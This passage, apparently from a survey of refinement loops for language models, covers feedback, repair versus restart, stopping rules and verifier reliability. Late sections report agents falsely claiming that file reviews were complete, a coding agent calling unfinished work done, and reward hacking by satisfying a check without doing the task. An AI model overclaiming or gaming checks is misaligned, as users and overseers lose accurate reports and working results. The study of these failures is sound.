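- **Compositional:** the text must have a given number of sentences, and must also avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

After each draft, the program reports every remaining violation, such as that the text has 112 words and needs eight more, or that a required phrase is missing. Each of the 19 models attempted 480 cases per family, with up to eight revisions per case. A case counted as a success only if a single draft met all its requirements. The table gives percentage success rates for eight of the models.

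| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5 | 58.8 | 99.8 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

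On the exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met the requirements in only 5.2% of its first drafts, but its success rate rose to 63.0% after two revisions and 96.0% after four. Qwen3 1.7B received the same kind of report but improved only from 0.2% to 1.5% after eight revisions.

Model size predicts these results poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, did better than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. The comparison may understate what the Qwen3 models can do, because the researchers switched off extended thinking in the models they ran themselves.

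The models' success rates differ mostly because of how they revise, rather than how much work their first drafts need. Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving several models the same drafts on 240 exact-length cases. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Starting from GLM's drafts, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%.

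In a further test, models had to make a fixed text between 1 and 50 words longer or shorter in a single edit. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, but 21% of its edits left the text further from the target than before. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged in half of its attempts. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when asked to shorten a text and added too little when asked to lengthen one. Some of these errors are probably due to limited ability. Language models read and write tokens rather than words, so a model may try to add eight words but miscount.

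### Drafts that come back

In most failed runs, the model repeated one of its earlier drafts exactly. This happened in 84.8% of the exact-length failures, 78.7% of the lexical ones and 90.2% of the compositional ones. The last three drafts were identical in 55.4%, 48.9% and 71.2% of failures respectively, even though the program had reported each time that the draft was wrong.

More rounds rarely helped. The researchers continued 144 of the failed runs to round 32. Twelve succeeded, 113 did not, and 19 filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Llama 3.1 8B produced ten of the twelve successes. On the exact-length tasks, runs that had repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjustment for how far the draft was from its target. Repetition may not be the cause, since a case too hard for the model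 could lead to both repetition and failure.

Earlier drafts in the prompt might encourage a model to copy them. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took runs on the exact-length task that had begun to repeat and continued each twice from the same draft and report, once with the earlier dialogue and once without it. Removing the dialogue raised the chance of writing something new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. In a wider test with three other models on the other task families, removing the dialogue sometimes made repetition more common, and success rates mostly changed little.

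Part of that odd result has a mechanical explanation. If a model's first revision repeats its first draft, deleting the earlier dialogue leaves the task, the draft and the report, which is the same prompt that produced the repeat. These models always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt produced the same output. When the researchers excluded such cases, some of the effects reversed. On 60 exact-length cases, switching to random sampling left Llama's success rate almost unchanged and lowered Qwen3 14B's from 18.3% to 13.3%.

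### Critiques written with the answer in hand

Word counts are a narrow test, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge in *Feedback Friction*. When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, and wrote a critique. A filter hid the final answer if the critique gave it away. The model being tested then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and critiques in the prompt.

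Detailed critiques helped a great deal. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with them, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. (Stechly and colleagues had found little benefit from extra detail on most of their puzzles.) But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached if it had used all the sound feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that level on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

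The researchers examined the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong after ten rounds, with and without extended thinking. Depending on the task, they attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to the model not using clear and accurate feedback. Bad feedback accounted for at most 30.8%. Another language model classified the failures, and it agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample. The 100% figures come from AIME and GPQA, where few questions may have remained. AIME 2024, for example, has only 30 problems.

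The failure is easy to see on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that never repeats a rejected answer must be right by its fourth attempt, but the models often kept returning to one or two wrong options. The researchers therefore had two Llama 4 models write 25 answers in each round and used software to discard any that had already failed. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but it remained below the ceiling. The cause of the remaining errors is unknown. They did not depend on the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions.

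The strongest newer models are much better at following corrections, at least explicit ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 satisfied almost every requirement in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, while other 2026 models, such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7 Plus, still failed often. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a similar gap between models on responses with planted faults. A larger model fixed 95.6% of the faults with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a smaller model fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. On more natural examples, the rates with feedback were lower, at 89% for the larger model and 53% for the smaller one. Neither study repeats the mathematics and science questions of *Feedback Friction*, where following a correct critique may require knowledge or skill that the model lacks.

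### Repair or start again

When a draft fails, the system can repair it or throw it away and ask the original question again. Let r be the chance that a repair succeeds and p the chance that a fresh attempt does, and let c[r] and c[p] be their costs in tokens. For the next step alone, repair is better value when

```
r / c[r] > p / c[p]
```

If a repair works 40% of the time and a fresh attempt 30%, repair is the better choice when both use the same number of tokens. But if a fresh attempt takes 1,000 tokens and a repair takes 1,500, because the model also writes a diagnosis, then 100,000 tokens produce about 27 successes through repair and 30 through fresh attempts. Both rates must be measured on problems where a draft has already failed, because those are harder than average.

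Olausson and colleagues found that r and p tend to rise and fall together, because both repairs and fresh attempts are more likely to succeed on an easy problem. Their results also favor using a budget for more drafts rather than more repairs per draft. With GPT-4 on difficult programming problems, ten drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 5% higher than the same number of fresh attempts, while two drafts with ten repairs each had a pass rate 3% lower than fresh attempts. Ten drafts are more likely than two to include one that is nearly right.

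*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of seeing a failed program from the effect of the feedback. Three small Qwen2.5-Coder models attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| What each retry included | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
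| Failed program, marked incorrect | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request for a diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models did best when they never saw their failed program, and seeing test results made no reliable difference for any of the three models. Fresh attempts also used the fewest tokens. When the failed program was in the prompt, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Including solutions to other tasks in the prompt did no harm, so the prompt's length was not the problem. Verma calls the effect anchoring. It did less harm in models whose first attempts were better, presumably because their failed programs were better starting points.

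This may explain why results for larger models look different. Arimbur found that capable models used tokens more efficiently when repairing an answer than when making a fresh attempt. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step before a repair increased the gain from repair by 5.5 points. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared successive refinement with a vote among parallel answers, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Refinement scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, whereas Mirzaei had found the opposite with smaller models in mathematics.

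*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested more recent models, comparing one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total amount of computing. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved more with the single long attempt, even though a problem counted as solved if any of the ten short attempts succeeded. Ten attempts did help on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, a medical test. Extra attempts are useful only when each one has enough computing to make progress. A long attempt differs somewhat from repeated repair, however, because the model can abandon an approach partway through without waiting for its answer to be checked.

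Repairing a draft makes most sense when it took a lot of work to produce, is mostly right and has a specific fault. Repair may also be the only feasible choice on very hard problems. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once independent sampling has solved the easy problems, solving each further problem often takes exponentially more computing. Starting over is better for short tasks and for drafts built on the wrong idea. It is also sensible when a revision repeats an earlier draft. Restarting after a few revisions helped in Xu and colleagues' programming contests.

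### What to keep between rounds

Starting again avoids anchoring but discards what the failed attempt revealed. One compromise is to keep a pool of candidates, like AlphaEvolve's database, so the system can return to an older program when the newest ones stop improving. Pools suit tasks where code can score each candidate, but copying candidates into every prompt is expensive, as it was for ShinkaEvolve in the same contests.

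A short record of what failed takes less space than the failed drafts and gives the model less text to copy. The record has to include what the failure implies. If a proof by induction breaks down, the theorem may still be true and need another method, but a counterexample shows that the theorem is false. Danus, a system for research mathematics (Liu, Gao and colleagues, *Danus*, 2026), makes this distinction for every stalled approach. In one project it recorded 239 failed paths alongside 63 proved results.

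*Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) keeps the memory in three shared documents. One holds ideas, conjectures and failed approaches, another detailed proofs, and the third the current result. In each round, one or more provers read the documents and work on the problem separately. A verifier then compares their responses and decides what to add or replace. The provers cannot edit the documents themselves.

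Bolzano attempted about 3,800 open problems taken from research papers, with two or four rounds per problem and no human guidance. It solved an estimated 200, though most of that estimate rests partly on language models' judgements. The firmest results are four answers to questions from papers at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The papers' authors confirmed all four, though they reviewed only the main idea for two of them. Bolzano was not compared with the same models working without it, so the benefit of the shared documents is unknown.

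Shared memory also spreads mistakes. If Bolzano's verifier accepts a false lemma, later provers can build on it, and Zámečník and colleagues warn that the provers may repeat it with growing confidence. Removing the lemma from the document does not remove the results that used it, so someone has to find those too.

### Danus and its graph of facts

Danus records these dependencies from the start. A main agent plans the work but doesn't write proofs. Three to nine workers each try to prove a small claim, and a verifier with a fresh context checks each proof. Danus stores each accepted claim as a "fact" in a shared graph, with its proof and links to the earlier facts it uses. A worker can then look up the few facts it needs without reading the whole argument. Plans, counterexamples and dead ends go into a separate shared memory that can't be cited as proof, and each worker keeps private notes.

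The largest published run concerned tangent classes of matroids, the problem Rethlas had tried and failed to solve three times. Seven workers proved 3,157 facts in about five days, in chains up to 54 facts long. According to Liu, the main theorem needed only 499 of them, while the earlier *Danus* paper gives 664. The other facts came from side results and abandoned approaches. Danus used the same worker and verifier models as Rethlas but had far more computing power and occasional advice from GPT-5.5 Pro, so its success doesn't show how much the graph contributed.

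A proof this long needs an extremely reliable verifier. If each of 499 facts had an independent 0.1% chance of being false, all of them would be true about 61% of the time. If each had a 1% chance, all of them would be true less than 1% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and some are harmless. For example, human reviewers found a lemma without a valid proof in the finished matroid paper, but the lemma was true and had a short proof.

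When someone finds a false fact, Danus deletes it and everything that depends on it. Suppose fact A supports B, and B supports C, while D depends only on other facts. Deleting A also deletes B and C but leaves D. This may delete true statements that have another proof, but no remaining fact depends on the error.

Danus needed this in a project on singularities, points where a geometric surface is not smooth. A published reference contained a wrong definition of "nilpotent". The verifier treats cited references as correct, so it accepted a proof that relied on the definition. The error went unnoticed until human experts read the finished manuscript. The graph then made it easy to trace the affected facts. Danus withdrew 23 of them, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof from the 687 facts that remained.

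Even when every fact in its graph is true, Danus can still introduce errors when it turns the graph into ordinary prose, because it shortens proofs and writes new passages to connect them. In one project, the draft misstated an important lemma whose underlying facts were sound. Liu and colleagues therefore send the whole manuscript back to the verifier, which rejected that draft until Danus corrected it.

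Liu considers Danus outdated for the strongest models. Its successor, Pharos, keeps the graph but gives workers harder claims, which take them one or two hours instead of about ten minutes. It also adds a "route board", a list of strategies with the status of each and what to try next. Each worker sees only the entry for its own route. With GPT-6 Astra, Pharos found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in algebraic geometry that had already been proved, in 20 hours without human help. GPT-6 Astra alone had not found one even with expert guidance. As with Danus, the two setups differ in memory, number of agents and amount of computing.

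## Deciding when to stop

Developers often say that a loop has "converged", but they use the word for four different events. Take the Python function that had to return the median of a list and pass three tests:

| Event | In the median example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The check passes | The third draft passes all three tests | The draft works on those lists, though it still crashes on an empty one |
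| The text stops changing | The model rereads its first draft and returns it unchanged | The model has no more edits to offer, but the draft is wrong |
| The score stops rising | Three drafts in a row pass two of the three tests | Recent revisions have not helped, but a new approach might |
| The budget runs out | The loop reaches its cap on rounds | Nothing about the draft |

A passed check is the only direct evidence that an answer is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the verifier is. Text that stops changing and scores that stop improving can still show that further rounds would probably waste money.

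### When the text stops changing

A model that polishes prose can quickly run out of edits. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning conference abstracts ten times each. In every round, the model saw only each paper's title and the latest version of its abstract.

The researchers measured each change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into the next. They divided this by the length of the longer version. An abstract counted as settled when two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of the text (24 characters in a 1,200-character abstract) and altered the word count by less than 3%.

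All 50 abstracts settled. At the model's default temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, the average change closely followed this curve:

```
change[t] = 0.0585 × e^(-0.923 × t) + 0.0070      (t = 0 for the first revision)
```

The first four revisions therefore change about 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% of the text. The change per round levels off at 0.7%, or about eight characters in a 1,200-character abstract.

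At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, every abstract reached an exact fixed point, after 2.60 revisions on average. At the default temperature, 94% reached one, after 4.66 revisions on average. Four of the abstracts at temperature 0 still changed again in the last round. A deterministic model could never leave a fixed point, so some randomness must have remained.

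To find out whether the abstracts had improved, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, evaluate ten of the temperature-0 sequences. It chose the tenth revision over both the original and the first revision in all ten cases. The average conciseness score rose from 3.9 out of 5 for the original to 4.2 after one revision and 5.0 after ten. The second increase is surprisingly large, since the text had usually almost stopped changing by the second revision. Ten abstracts evaluated by one model are weak evidence of better writing, and nobody checked the abstracts' claims against the papers.

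Edit distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence changes only four characters, so a revision could reverse a paper's main finding and still count as almost no change. A fixed point of the text is also different from the accuracy limit Upp. At that limit, individual answers can keep switching between right and wrong while the overall share of right answers stays constant.

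### Drafts that cycle or drift

The instructions in that experiment favoured stability, since GPT-5.5 was meant to leave good sentences alone and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, instead asked eight older models to paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The text tended to alternate between two wordings, with each version resembling the one from two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means identical, that resemblance was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. The pattern persisted when the prompt or the model changed from round to round, and it also appeared when models polished text or translated it back and forth. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that the same model's output could settle, oscillate or keep drifting, depending only on the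 prompt.

Cycles matter more in code. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) describes repeated bug-fixing that alternates forever between a correct program and an incorrect one. The cap on rounds then determines which program is returned, depending on whether it is even or odd. Some of the fixed points in the study were equally uninformative, because the program stopped changing only when the model's "fix" was identical to the code it replaced or when the software could not find the passage the model tried to change.

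A stopping rule that compares each draft only with the previous one will miss a cycle. Comparing it with every earlier draft takes almost no extra computation, and would also catch the repeated drafts that were common in failed runs with exact feedback. A stable length does not by itself show that the drafts have stopped changing. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, which stayed between 200 and 300 words long, but about 30% of the distinct words were new each time.

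Small changes can also add up to serious damage. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 editing interactions. The errors were sparse but severe, the kind that edit distance is least likely to detect. The tasks required substantial edits, so they are a harsher test than polishing an abstract.

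### When the score levels off

The most common stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared a cap of six rounds with a rule that stops when successive drafts mean nearly the same thing. A small Llama model answered 60 questions that required facts from several passages, and another copy of the model criticised the answers. For the second rule, software converted each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the loop stopped once these numbers had barely changed for two rounds in a row.

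This stopping rule used 38% fewer tokens than running to the six-round cap, with no detectable loss of quality. Keeping the first draft used 86% fewer tokens and scored slightly higher, though that difference could be chance. Since revision did not improve the answers here, the stopping rule mainly reduced the number of wasted tokens. A loop that waited for the critic's approval ran all six rounds.

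Shrivastava also tried using a model judge to detect when quality had stopped improving. This loop ran for fewer rounds than the capped loop but cost more than twice as much, because the judge had to score every draft. Returning the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gain is probably not real, because the same noisy judge chose the best draft and measured it, and noise inflates the highest score, as it would among 96 identical recipes.

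Some systems require two signals before they stop early. *AstroReview* (2025), which revises proposals for telescope time, stops when successive drafts are more than 90% similar and their scores differ by less than one point. Requiring both is meant to prevent random variation in either one from ending the loop too soon. The system stops after three rounds even if these conditions aren't met.

A score can even keep rising while the answers get worse. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied loops in which both the verifier and the reviser make mistakes. Let b be the estimated chance that the current draft is right, α the recovery rate and β the harm rate. Another revision is worthwhile only if

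```
b < α / (α + β)
```

The right-hand side is the same accuracy limit, applied to a single draft. If the limit is 80%, the loop should revise a draft that is 70% likely to be right and keep one that is 90% likely to be right. The loop estimates b from eight verifier votes on each draft, after calibration on a sample of votes and up to 300 labelled revisions.

The researchers tested this rule on school word problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 70.0% without revision, 11.6% after five compulsory revisions, and 72.2% with the rule, which revised each answer 0.72 times on average. The drop to 11.6% came from a stress test in which the researchers deliberately gave the reviser an unsuitable prompt. In a more favourable setting, five revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, and the rule reached only 84.5% because it stopped revising too early.

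The rule also needs a verifier that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the verifier could barely do this, accuracy fell from 80.3% without revision to 22.3% with the rule. With a cruder policy, which kept the current answer unless a new one received at least five more votes out of eight, accuracy was 79.3%. It misses some improvements but doesn't require estimates of the error rates.

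Accuracy can also fall without an artificial handicap. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B gradually lost accuracy as it refined its own solutions, while a vote among independent solutions became steadily more accurate.

### A unanimous vote of sixteen

Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline accepted a proof after five clean passes. NVIDIA's system for the 2026 Olympiad was stricter. As Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, it used three versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. One was the general release, and the other two had extra training in writing proofs, one from worked examples and the other by reinforcement learning. The system had no proof checker, web access or other tools. For each problem, it worked as follows:

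1. The three models write 384 proofs, using eight prompts that recommend different strategies.
2. The two specially trained models judge each proof eight times each. A judgement is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor faults and 0 for one with serious errors.
3. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements are 1.
4. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-rated proofs from all rounds so far, and the models use the judges' criticisms to write 192 revisions.
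5. The search ends after a round with an accepted proof, or after eight rounds. If it has accepted several proofs, each gets another 48 judgements, and the system submits the one with the highest average score. If it has accepted none, it submits the highest-rated one.

The system scored 30 points out of 42, just above the gold-medal cutoff of 29. It received full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The searches for those two continued until time ran out, so neither produced a proof that passed all 16 judgements. Every proof that met the unanimous rule therefore received full marks.

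The system's average scores were less reliable. They put its total at about 32 points, as did a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The two points above the official total came from Problems 3 and 6, where every model-based assessment gave the proofs more credit than the official graders did. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared blind spot.

The system found all six of its submitted proofs in the first 100 minutes of each 4.5-hour session, and its scores then stayed flat until the end. The researchers let it continue after the contest. Nearly eight and a half hours into the search, after several hours without progress, it found a better proof for Problem 6. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave this proof 4 points out of 7.

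Before the contest, the researchers ran the system on 30 practice problems worth 210 points. The table gives the outside jury's total for accepted proofs, with the number of accepted proofs in brackets. In the first three columns, one model wrote, judged and revised the proofs.

| After round | General model | Trained on examples | Trained by reinforcement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 (5) | 70 (10) | 47 (7) | 91 (13) |
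| 2 | 72 (12) | 98 (14) | 82 (12) | 160 (23) |
| 3 | 93 (15) | 112 (16) | 109 (16) | 167 (24) |
| 4 | 114 (18) | 126 (18) | 137 (20) | 167 (24) |
| 6 | 142 (22) | 147 (21) | 151 (22) | 167 (25) |
| 8 | 145 (23) | 147 (21) | 152 (23) | 167 (25) |
| 8, plus best unaccepted proofs | 162 | 165 | 180 | 188 |

The combined system made most of its progress in the first two rounds, though it used more computation than the single models. In round six it accepted one more proof, which was rated complete in all 16 judgements, but its score did not rise because the jury gave that proof zero. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its answer.

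### What acceptance is worth

To compare acceptance rules, Moshkov and colleagues audited 300 proofs from the practice run, 25 of which the system had accepted. They counted a proof as right if the outside jury gave it 7 out of 7.

| Acceptance rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 votes of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained by reinforcement, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
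| Trained on examples, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained models, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained models, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained models, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The two trained models work well together because they reject different proofs. The model trained on examples accepted eight wrong proofs on its own. The other trained model rejected six of those eight, while the general model would have rejected only two.

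As with OSVerify, the chance that an accepted proof is correct also depends on how common correct proofs are. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidates are correct. The unanimous rule accepts about 9 of the 50 correct proofs and about 10 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 47% of accepted proofs are correct. If the rule tolerates two dissenting votes, it accepts about 20 correct proofs and 162 wrong ones, so only about 11% of accepted proofs are correct. If half the candidates were correct, these percentages would be 94% for the unanimous rule and 70% for the looser one.

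These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The researchers deliberately filled the audit with difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the wrong ones were unusually hard to recognise. In the practice run, 23 of the 25 accepted proofs were right. The 1.1% rate is also based on two wrong proofs, one of which the jury had marked down by one point for a minor fault. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 2.7%, and at 2.7% an accepted proof in the example would be right 27% of the time.

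Rejecting four out of five correct proofs can be reasonable because a false accept does more harm than a false reject. A false accept ends the search with a wrong answer. A false reject mainly adds computation. The proof stays in the pool with a high score, the models can revise it in the next round, and the system can still submit it if nothing passes.

This holds only if the loop keeps rejected drafts. GPT-4 lost some of its own correct graph colourings when it rejected and replaced them. NVIDIA's team found a similar danger when it tried a cheaper filter that gave each first-round proof only three judgements and kept the best 32. For problems that the full system had solved after revision, the team traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. The cheaper filter would have discarded that draft in 44% of cases. Human experts checked 14 of the proofs that would have been lost this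 way and found 13 fully correct.

### Sampling until something passes

Retrying after every rejection raises the chance of finding a right answer, but also the chance that the verifier will accept a wrong one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this with short programming tasks. Models wrote programs until one passed the original tests, and the researchers then ran a much larger set of tests to find wrong programs that the original tests had missed.

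More attempts cannot remove false passes, which are wrong programs that pass the check. If 80% of the programs that pass are right, then sampling until one passes gives an accuracy of at most 80%, however many attempts are allowed. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will still be more accurate. The researchers found that weaker models produced more false passes, so many of them could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

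The false passes also became more common as the number of attempts grew. Each attempt is independent of the last, but easy tasks tend to be solved early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Suppose half of 100 tasks are easy, and each attempt at one succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise fails the tests. On each hard task, an attempt has a 1% chance of being right and a 4% chance of being wrong but passing. After one attempt per task, about 40 right programs and 2 wrong ones have passed. With unlimited attempts, all 50 easy tasks are solved, but the 50 hard tasks produce about 10 right programs and 40 wrong ones.

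If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy in this example is to stop after three attempts. By then the loop has solved nearly all the easy tasks, and further attempts mostly produce wrong programs that pass the check. In one of the experiments, where a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When errors were harmful enough, the best policy was to make no attempts.

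Stroebl and colleagues tested models that are now old, and false passes rose only slowly for some of them. They also did not study revision, which might solve some hard tasks that fresh attempts cannot. But any loop that keeps trying until an imperfect verifier approves faces the same selection effect. The wrong proof that NVIDIA's system accepted in round six fits this pattern, since the system had accepted only one other in the previous three rounds, but a single case is weak evidence.

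### How coding agents stop

Current coding agents combine several of these conditions. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, an ordinary run of its Codex agent ends when the task is complete or the user cancels it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) explains that an ordinary Claude Code run ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information, so the model that did the work also decides whether it is done.

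For longer tasks, both agents have a `/goal` command that lets the user set a condition for finishing. In Claude Code, a separate small model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and, according to Anthropic's documentation, returns one of three verdicts. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the model's reason as guidance. "Met" ends the run as a success, and "impossible" ends it as a failure with a recorded reason. The run also pauses if the agent goes several turns without using a tool, and users can include a limit on turns or time in the condition.

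The small model cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the agent has put into the conversation. The documentation therefore recommends conditions that the agent's output can show have been met, such as a test command finishing without errors. Users who want a firmer check can attach a script that runs whenever the agent tries to stop.

In OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model doing the work also decides whether the goal is complete, without a separate judge. It may mark the goal as complete only after comparing it with evidence such as changed files, test results and benchmark output. If the goal is to cut a website's response time below 120 milliseconds without breaking any tests, it is incomplete if the time has only dropped from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if the time is below 120 but a test fails. A run can also end because the user stops it, the budget runs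 out, or the model hits a problem that only the user can resolve. OpenAI states explicitly that reaching the budget does not count as completing the goal.

These documents describe how the agents should behave, but neither company reports in them how often an agent stops too early or wrongly declares success.

### Reporting a failure

A loop that stops without an accepted answer can still return something useful if the user knows what it is. OpenAI's guide recommends that a blocked agent report what it tried, what evidence it gathered, what stopped it and what it needs next. Shrivastava's loop returns the reason for stopping with every answer, so the user can tell a draft that stopped changing from one that the critic approved.

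Agents do not reliably give such reports on their own. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The researchers sorted the reports from these incomplete runs into three groups:

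- **Admission:** 19.6% disclosed that the review was incomplete.
- **Omission:** 27.5% did not mention the gap.
- **Overclaim:** 52.8% falsely claimed to have covered everything.

The measure was lenient, since seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as reading it. The prompts had also asked the agents to explain what they had covered. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only about 10% of its incomplete runs, but said nothing about the gap in 66%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

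An agent's report that its work is complete can be wrong even when tests pass. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent had to create the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but for some tables the code returned before creating the indexes.

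The safest source for a failure report is therefore the harness, which records every test result and knows which rule ended the run. If the median loop had run out of budget after its second draft, the report could read:

```
status:         budget reached, no draft accepted
best draft:     y[1], passes 2 of 3 tests
still failing:  [4, 1, 3, 2] returned 3, expected 2.5
tried:          middle element; middle element after sorting
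next step:      average the two middle values for lists of even length
```

The harness can write the first three lines from its own records, leaving only the last two to the model.

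## Answers that pass the check but fail the purpose

A draft program can pass every test in the harness and still be useless. The median function that passed its three tests but crashed on an empty list contained an honest mistake. A function that stored the expected answers for those three lists would also pass, but it would be wrong on almost every other list. *Gaming the check*, which researchers usually call reward hacking, means satisfying the verifier without doing what the task was for.

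A single answer only occasionally benefits from a flaw in the verifier. But a loop produces many drafts, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and gives the model the verifier's criticisms. Drafts that benefit from a flaw are therefore more likely to survive, whether or not the model has detected the flaw.

### What selection does to a score

Suppose each candidate's measured score is its true quality plus an independent error. Both follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread (standard deviation). A high score is then, on average, half quality and half luck:

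```
measured score        = true quality + error
expected true quality = measured score × V[q] / (V[q] + V[e])
                      = measured score × 1/2      when V[q] = V[e]
```

V[q] and V[e] are the variances of quality and error, which are the squares of their spreads. Variances add, so the spread of measured scores is √2, or about 1.41, times the spread of true quality. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 spreads above the mean. The top-scoring candidate of 100 therefore has a measured score about 3.5 true-quality spreads above the mean on average, but its true quality is only about 1.8 spreads above.

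Selection still helps, since a candidate picked at random would be worth 0 on average. The outcome is much worse if a few candidates exploit a flaw in the check to get the top score regardless of their quality. The last column below assumes that one candidate in 1,000 does this and that these candidates are of average quality.

| Candidates | Best measured score, no exploits | True quality of the winner, no exploits | True quality of the winner, with rare exploits |
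|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

If an average of one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the check, a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one that does, and that candidate will get the top score. Beyond some point, a longer search makes the returned answer worse while its score keeps rising. Revision can reach that point sooner than independent sampling, because the feedback may lead the model towards the flaw. If feedback raised the rate to one draft in 20, 100 drafts would almost certainly include an exploit.

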